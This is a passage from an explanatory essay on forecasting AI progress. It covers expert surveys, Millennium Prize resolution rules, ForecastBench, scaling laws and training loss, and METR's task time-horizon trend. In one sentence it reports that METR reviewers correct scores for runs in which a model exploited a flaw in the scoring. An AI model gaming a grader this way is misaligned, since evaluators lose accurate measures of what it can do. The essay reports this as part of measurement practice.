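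Revenue then grew by a factor of about 4.8 in a year, also faster than they expected. Epoch AI gives this more weight than the old baseline, because many of the written explanations assumed that revenue would only double or triple each year. Even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. For the median forecast, though, the two causes mattered about equally. The old baseline made it too low by a factor of 1.36, and the growth assumption by a factor of 1.4.

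The respondents underestimated how quickly AI revenue would grow, which is more surprising given how optimistic they were about AI's abilities. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less.

Their background may help explain why they overestimated public concern. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, and some expected job losses and safety worries to make AI a leading public issue. But many may just have picked a small round number. In a poll of 1,000 people, 0.6% is six respondents and 2% is twenty, so the question is a poor measure of forecasting skill.

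### Short and long timelines

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but they were not more accurate. On the survey's scoring scale, where higher is better, the first group averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions and the second group averaged 0.059. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, and a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

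The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the median respondent expected human-level machines in 2030 and that the benchmark forecasts were about right. It says that, taken naively, this would mean AI is roughly on track for 2030. But respondents who expected human-level machines later predicted the benchmark scores just as well. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is far off because they think benchmarks leave out much of what makes work difficult, and one year of scores cannot settle that disagreement.

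The survey's rankings also depended on when people answered. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st out of 413 overall, but eighth among the 138 who had answered before o3.

AI Digest's next survey closed on 25 January 2026. It covered topics including benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, and its forecasts will not be resolved until the year ends.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

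The AI Digest respondents were volunteers, many already worried about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute instead selected people whom policymakers might consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also asks 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public the same questions, and plans to continue until 2028.

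Each monthly wave has a theme, such as scientific discovery or the use of AI at work. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote explanations for their forecasts. Repeating questions shows how opinions change. In the eighth wave, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists updated a forecast from the first wave about AI's impact on society and predicted the length of tasks AI would complete.

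The experts disagreed widely, but computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups. Across the questions that let experts express uncertainty, about half the total variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The panel's median can therefore suggest more agreement and certainty than the experts had.

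An outdated baseline also made one of these forecasts hard to interpret. The question asked what share of American working hours would involve help from generative AI in 2030. The form gave the current figure as 2%, from an early version of a study, but a later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts' median forecast was 18%, which Murphy and colleagues describe as about four times the current level, though it was nine times the figure respondents were shown. If respondents were thinking in multiples of the current figure, the newer one would have led them to answer about 37%, but if they were estimating the 2030 level directly, their answer would have stayed the same.

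### A vote share reported as a probability

The first wave described three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant; in the moderate one, an effective collaborator; and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people in most fields. In the early report, the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

A reader noticed that the question had asked respondents to predict what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, rather than how probable each scenario was. In December 2030 the institute will ask panellists which scenario best matches what has happened. Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 20% of the panel to call it rapid. Another sees a 20% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. Both answer 20%, although the first expert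 gives the rapid scenario almost no chance of winning the vote.

The reader also objected that the report had left out the words "best matches". The scenarios are detailed, and the world could resemble one more than the others without matching every detail. The institute accepted the criticism and revised the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The forecasts did not change, but readers can no longer compare them directly with an AI company leader's claim that human-level AI is likely by a certain year.

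### Solving a Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems and offered $1 million for each. Only one had been solved by 2025, when respondents in the panel's second wave estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to do so. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. A straight line between the last two forecasts reaches 50% in 2038. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

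AI solved two of the problems within three months in 2026. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. One of the company's internal systems produced the proof, and Quanta Magazine reported that it had been checked in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November, and that Anthropic's Claude had helped to find it. That proof has also passed computer checks.

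The median forecast was about twelve years too late about what AI could do, but whether it will be scored that way depends on the resolution rule. The question resolves "yes" only if there are credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. In the second case, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and unlikely to have been produced without AI.

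The possible Brier scores for the median forecasts are:

| Deadline | Forecast | Score if "yes" | Score if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update*, published on 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis "a moment of enormous historic significance". It also said that reaching a rigorous human understanding would be arduous, and defended its unhurried process for evaluating solutions. A generous judge could treat the update as a credible report that AI has helped to find a solution, but a stricter one would wait for Clay to accept the proof.

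The strictest reading of the resolution rule would require the Clay Mathematics Institute to award its prize, although the rule doesn't say so. Clay requires that at least two years pass after a solution is published in a suitable outlet and that mathematicians generally accept it. The 2026 proofs therefore couldn't win a prize before late 2028, so the forecast for 2027 would resolve "no". The only earlier award came more than seven years after the solution appeared, and a similar delay would make the 2030 forecast resolve "no" too.

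The resolution rule also makes it hard to tell what the experts believed about AI. Many who gave low probabilities said that Clay's waiting period made the earlier deadlines almost impossible to meet. An expert who saw a 30% chance of a proof by 2027, and a one-in-three chance that Clay would confirm it in time, would have answered 10%. But others argued that language models could not do creative mathematics of this kind, or that the problems would require entirely new types of AI, and those arguments have not held up.

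Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so within a year and a half. A competitor produced the Navier–Stokes proof about 20 months later. A quarter of the experts had given at least a 20% chance by 2027, and a tenth at least 44.5%.

Forecasts on Metaculus used different rules. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) required AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035. That question could remain open even after Clay recognises a solution, because people also worked on the 2026 proofs. The European Mathematical Society notes in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) that OpenAI's paper credits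 mathematicians and AI models working together. Another Metaculus question, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), had 230 forecasters and stood at 38%.

### When AI would match superforecasters

The panel also forecast AI's progress at forecasting. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics, and from prediction platforms, where they often concern one-off events. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

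AI had roughly caught up with superforecasters by July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that a system exactly as good as the superforecasters would do at least this badly about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but do not prove it, since a slightly worse system could easily produce them. The question about beating superforecasters is therefore still unsettled, although 2028 now looks more likely to be too late than too early.

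Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most and experts underestimated it somewhat less, while AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. He suggests that events the leaders expected within six months took six to eighteen months. But on ForecastBench, the superforecasters gave the earliest date of the three groups on the panel. They may have known more about this task than the experts did, but they also had doubts about the test.

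Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) raises several objections to the benchmark's comparison of superforecasters with AI systems. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its objections deserve an answer. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and the AI systems now answer different questions, so the benchmark adjusts scores for difficulty, which adds uncertainty. Many questions reward quick access to data more than judgement. ForecastBench also tests many systems, so one may eventually win by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of a lucky win, the chance of at least one lucky win would be 64%.

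The July results weaken some of these objections. In February, Good Judgment pointed out that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI system on questions from prediction platforms. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on those questions. On a preliminary ranking that used only the data questions, 17 submissions were ahead of the superforecasters. That result is harder to attribute to one lucky system, although all 17 could have benefited from the same easy questions. The old human baseline remains a serious problem. The Forecasting Research Institute says the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

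### People and bots on the same questions

Metaculus avoided the old baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same questions. From January to April 2026, ten of its professional forecasters competed with AI bots on 99 questions, all of which closed or resolved within months. Metaculus chose a team of the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection. It then combined each side's forecasts.

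The score for a yes-or-no question was 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. Zero means the two groups did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. On yes-or-no questions, that average means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 1% lower than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025, the average was −20, equivalent to a probability about 18% lower.

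The professionals' remaining lead could easily be due to chance. But nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every individual bot, so much of the bots' strength came from combining their forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half before each question closed, while the professionals had three days and could discuss their answers. The test therefore compares AI with well-organised people over only a few months, and cannot show whether either side can forecast a decade of AI progress.

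## Predicting models from computing power and training loss

The panels of 2025 and 2026 had to guess what AI companies would build next, but a company about to train a model already knows how much computing power it will use. From that it can often predict the model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts unseen text. Such predictions are among the most accurate forecasts in AI, but turning them into forecasts of test scores or dates requires further assumptions.

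### Scaling laws

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. To measure the loss, researchers give the model new text, record the probability p it assigned to each token that came next, and average −ln(p) over all the tokens. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one in eight, the loss would be ln(8), or about 2.1. The 8 is the model's perplexity, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

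Loss tends to fall along a power law as computing power grows:

L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−b)

Here C is the computing power used for training and L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. Researchers estimate L∞, a and b from small training runs and use the formula to predict the loss of a large one.

Suppose three small training runs, each with ten times the computing power of the last, have losses of 2.000, 1.794 and 1.631. The loss fell by 0.206 and then by 0.163, which is 79% as much. If the loss follows a power law, each further tenfold increase in computing power will reduce it by 79% as much as the one before.

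| Computing power | Loss | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | measured |
| 10 | 1.794 | measured |
| 100 | 1.631 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1.398 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.316 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.251 | forecast |

Small measurement errors grow when forecasts extrapolate this far. If the measurement from the third run had been 1.636, the last forecast would be 1.293, so an error of 0.005 would have grown about eightfold. Using more than three small runs reduces this problem.

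The forecast also assumes that the large run follows the same recipe as the small ones. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) found that when training settings were adjusted for each model size in a particular way, models of different sizes followed the same loss curve after simple rescaling. A lab could compare a large run with that curve during training.

### The GPT-4 prediction

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecast of this kind. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss from models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which was not in the training data, and the prediction was very close.

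OpenAI also used models trained with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of short Python programs. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was again very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

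OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate, which captures progress that an ordinary score does not show. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and one that solves it once in 100 would both usually score zero on a single try. The method works only where small models succeed often enough for researchers to estimate their pass rates, which is why OpenAI excluded the hardest problems.

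The same report describes a trend that reversed. Earlier models had done worse as they grew larger on a task called hindsight neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. GPT-4 did very well on the task, although extending the earlier trend would have predicted a poor score.

### Why test scores are harder to predict

Many tests give no credit for partial success. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, the model must get all of them right, and errors are independent. Halving the error rate per step again and again gives these scores:

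| Errors per step | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.004% |
| 20% | 1% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 2.5% | 60% |

The model improves steadily, but its score on a test of 100 problems would barely change at first and then rise suddenly. A forecaster who saw only the first two scores would have little to extrapolate from.

Later training stages change scores without changing the pretraining loss. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and teaches it to work through problems at length. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. How a model is used also affects its scores, as when Minerva improved by choosing its most common answer.

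Comparing losses can also mislead when the training data differ, because a model trained on more computer code will usually predict code better even if it has not improved at anything else. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared models and datasets from 2019 to 2025 by test scores instead of loss, although this made the results noisier.

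*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing results and found that task scores improved predictably with falling loss in only 39% of cases. In the others, scores jumped suddenly, got worse with scale, or showed no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could change the pattern completely.

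The 39% figure covers individual tasks and mostly small models, so it does not mean that 61% of forecasts for large models will fail. Averages over many tasks are smoother, as in Epoch AI's analysis of MMLU, but they are not a reliable guide to whether a model will be able to do a particular task.

### From computing power to dates

With a scaling law, a forecaster can estimate the loss a model will reach if a company trains it in a certain way with a certain amount of computing power. To forecast the loss of models in December 2028, the forecaster must also predict how much computing power companies will use by then, how much better their methods and data will be, and whether the training runs will succeed.

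In the invented example above, suppose a lab has trained a model with 10,000 units of computing power and plans to use 100,000 within two years, so the forecast is that loss will fall from 1.398 to 1.316 by then. If the larger run is delayed past that date, loss will still be 1.398 after two years, and the forecast will have missed the entire fall even if the scaling law is exactly right. If the lab completes the run nine months late, a chart of loss against time will stay flat for those two years and later drop steeply.

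Better methods and data reduce the computing power needed for a given result, and a forecast that gives a date has to account for this too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, in which the requirement halves every 8, 7½ or 6 months. The 6-month estimate is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Small differences between these rates compound, so over three years a halving time of 8 months gives a 23-fold gain in efficiency and one of 6 months gives a 64-fold gain.

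Patel and Han's experiments suggest slower progress. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold to 4-fold in the other three estimates. But Patel and Han used only public methods and data, and their models were far smaller than those of leading companies.

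Size may explain part of the difference, because some improvements help large models much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and another in 2026 with three times as many. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods seem about 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, however, they might be only 2.5 times as efficient. A forecaster who assumes that computing power will stop growing while efficiency keeps improving at its old rate would therefore overestimate progress.

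### The fall in loss since early 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that AI companies should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood.

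Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two connected straight lines to the losses, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell by less than 0.1 between 2022 and February 2026, and by about 0.12 in the following nine months.

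Under scaling laws, a forecaster would normally expect training loss to fall by less each year. In the invented example, if computing power grows tenfold every year, loss falls by 0.206, then 0.163, then 0.130, and so on. If the decline speeds up, either computing power or efficiency must have begun to grow much faster, or something must have held them back before.

The factor of seven is less certain than the fact that loss fell faster. METR puts the increase at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written summary on the Swedish news site Techkoll. The ratio is sensitive to the fit because the earlier rate was close to zero. If loss had earlier been falling by 0.044 a year instead of 0.022, the same recent rate would be only 3.5 times as fast.

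The measurements are also in doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer divides the same text into 8% fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and an equally good model will have a loss per token about 9% higher. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the change could have hidden real progress before 2026 and made the later acceleration look larger. It could not have caused the steep fall, which began almost two years after GPT-4o came out.

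### Delayed improvements or faster research?

One possible cause of the acceleration is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, gw (2026) proposes a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements its researchers had built up, and then used computing power it had been holding until it had a successful method. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, long enough for another large training run. gw does not claim to be certain of this explanation, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default.

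GPT-4.5's history supports this account. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much computing power as its predecessor, but OpenAI quietly retired it and put its effort into reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had a similar loss to GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. OpenAI could therefore reach a lower loss well before the break, but at a cost it was apparently unwilling to keep paying.

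Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This also fits the explanation that OpenAI was catching up after a delay, because a company that had not stalled would have had less to catch up on. However, a delay at OpenAI cannot explain why Anthropic's loss fell faster at all. The two companies used different text, so the sizes of their falls cannot be compared directly.

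If 2026 was a year of catching up, the annual decline in OpenAI's loss should slow to around its average since 2022, roughly 0.04 to 0.05, but if research itself has become faster, the decline could stay near 0.156 a year. The difference would be large enough to see by the end of 2027. Pachocki has forecast that a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. He gave no probability, so his forecast will be hard to score.

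### What the loss leaves out

If a lower loss makes models more capable, capability should also have grown faster in early 2026. METR found no such speedup in either the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, or its own METR Capability Index.

Progress in AI capability had sped up earlier, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of four measures accelerated around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before answering. The fourth measure used unusual programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, perhaps because companies had not trained their models for such conditions.

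In a note published on 5 December 2026 and summarised by Techkoll, three METR researchers offered an explanation for the mismatch. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use longer output to produce better answers. When models get better at using longer output, their benchmark scores can rise even if the loss barely changes, and both indices let models write at length. The balance between these two abilities has varied across OpenAI's models. Capability could then have grown at a fairly steady pace while the main source of improvement shifted from longer reasoning to better pretraining. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

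Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls training loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Techkoll reports that he found large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised scores on the Epoch index while hardly changing the loss. Limits based on loss alone could therefore push companies towards reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

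The capability indices can also mislead forecasters because the leading company changes. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous page of comments begun in 2024, separates the Epoch index by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled once, in late 2025. A forecaster who watched only the best available model might mistake these for two successive doublings in the speed of AI progress. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. The data since Anthropic's change are sparse, so this explanation is uncertain, but it gives a reason not to assume that a third doubling is coming.

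Someone who could forecast a model's loss accurately would still not know what the model could do. After OpenAI released its figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Forecasters who care about practical work have therefore looked for a trend in the tasks that models can complete, such as how long those tasks take a person.

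## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

METR publishes the best-known trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long they take humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A doubling time is easy to extrapolate, so forecasters soon used this one to predict what AI would be able to do a year ahead. Some timelines for human-level AI, including the AI Futures Project's, also build on the trend.

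### From timed people to a doubling time

METR's January 2026 test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from seconds to more than a day, and a computer can score the answers.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals to work as quickly as they can, usually collects about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, if the successful attempts took one hour and four hours, the task length is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. Most long tasks are in this group. METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

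The AI model then attempts each task six times, using software that gives it tools. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring, and correct those scores. METR next fits a logistic curve relating the model's chance of success, p, to the task length, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). It is about 1.39 when p is 80%, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β). If α is 4.2, β is 0.7 and t is in minutes, the curve gives:

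| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| About 4 hours | 20% |
| About 17 hours | 6% |

This invented model has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

METR plots the models' horizons against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. If the horizon is H₀ now and doubles every D months, the forecast for s months ahead is H₀ × 2^(s/D).

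A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though it is often misread as the time a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, and an employee who knew the code might need much less time.

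### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explained the reasoning. Two doublings a year, a rule of thumb based on the long-run trend, gave 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. In footnotes to the post, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's blog, compares the forecast with what three doubling times would have implied from a five-hour start:

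| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| From 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

The longest extrapolation is more than three times the shortest, although all three extend the same series from the same point. Cotra's median implies a doubling time of 5.3 months and the top of the range implies four months, so both of the faster trends were outside the range. In effect, Cotra gave less than a 20% chance that the horizon would keep growing as fast as it had since 2024. The extrapolations were also slightly too low, because Cotra counted from the start of January although Opus 4.5 had come out on 24 November. Including those five weeks raises them to about 19, 53 and 68 hours.

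Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. One more doubling would reach the forecast's median. By 5 March, with ten months of the year left, Cotra had concluded that the forecast was much too conservative.

The 12-hour estimate was weak evidence on its own. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end was no higher than METR's central estimate for Opus 4.5. Cotra put more weight on the individual results. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four in all six runs. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, imperfectly, from very precise specifications. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. A doubling time of 3.5 months, starting from 12 hours in early February,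 gives roughly that figure.

### Choosing how much of the past to extend

Cotra decided in hindsight that the trend over the previous year would have been a better guide than the trend over the previous seven. That was true in this case, but a short window contains few models, so one unusual release can change the trend. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for the year to date, compared with 185 days in 2024. With the full year's data, the 2025 figure fell to about 107 days. As in Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts, an error in the rate matters more the further ahead the forecast goes.

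The doubling time also depends on the tasks. Two weeks after Cotra's forecast, METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. But the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. At the 89-day rate, five hours would grow to 86 hours in a year, twice what Cotra would have forecast from the 118-day trend.

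A forecaster who could not choose between Cotra's three windows could have given each a third of the probability. The median would then have been about 43 hours, and a range that reflected the forecaster's uncertainty would have run from below 16 hours to well above 54.

Some people expected too much progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached just over two hours. In February 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending. METR's November 2026 figures show no slowdown yet, but the forecast period runs through 2027.

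### The expert panel's forecast

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in its monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, to forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

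On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This was above the public's median forecast and within 10% of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

Growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours between late April and December means one doubling about every seven months. The median expert's forecast therefore matches METR's original trend, although METR had published much faster recent rates in January. A doubling time of 118 days would have given a forecast of 6.7 hours. The baseline was also a problem, as in AI Digest's question about revenue. METR needs at least a week or two to test a model and doesn't test some models, so the longest published horizon can be shorter than that of the best available model.

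The panel also predicted when a model would first succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Mythos has reached 3.1 hours, which is 1.4 doublings short of eight. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, closing that gap would take less than ten months, and the experts' date would be about three years too late. The outcome isn't known yet, but the experts can be right only if the trend slows sharply.

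### Ten forecasts about particular tasks

In January Cotra had also made ten forecasts about tasks in five fields. Each field had an easier task, which Cotra thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. In August, Planned Obsolescence gave their status as follows:

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
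| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film that could pass for a festival entry: not done |
| Game design | Make a basic visual novel: probably done | Make a game as good as a leading text adventure: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: disputed |

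If the probabilities were right, about five of the ten forecasts should come true by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). By 13 August, two clearly had come true, one probably had, and two were in doubt. That fits the probabilities well so far, though more could still come true. Cotra judged that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, and that mathematics was well ahead while logistics and video were roughly on track.

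The scoring left room for judgement. Cotra scored these forecasts personally, with help from two AI models. The dispute over the mathematics paper arose because AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted it could explain the results well enough to write the paper itself. Cotra had also chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

### When the tasks run out

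By this time METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. In February 2026 it described its new suite, then only weeks old, as nearly saturated. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra's median of 24 hours was therefore longer than the suite could reliably measure.

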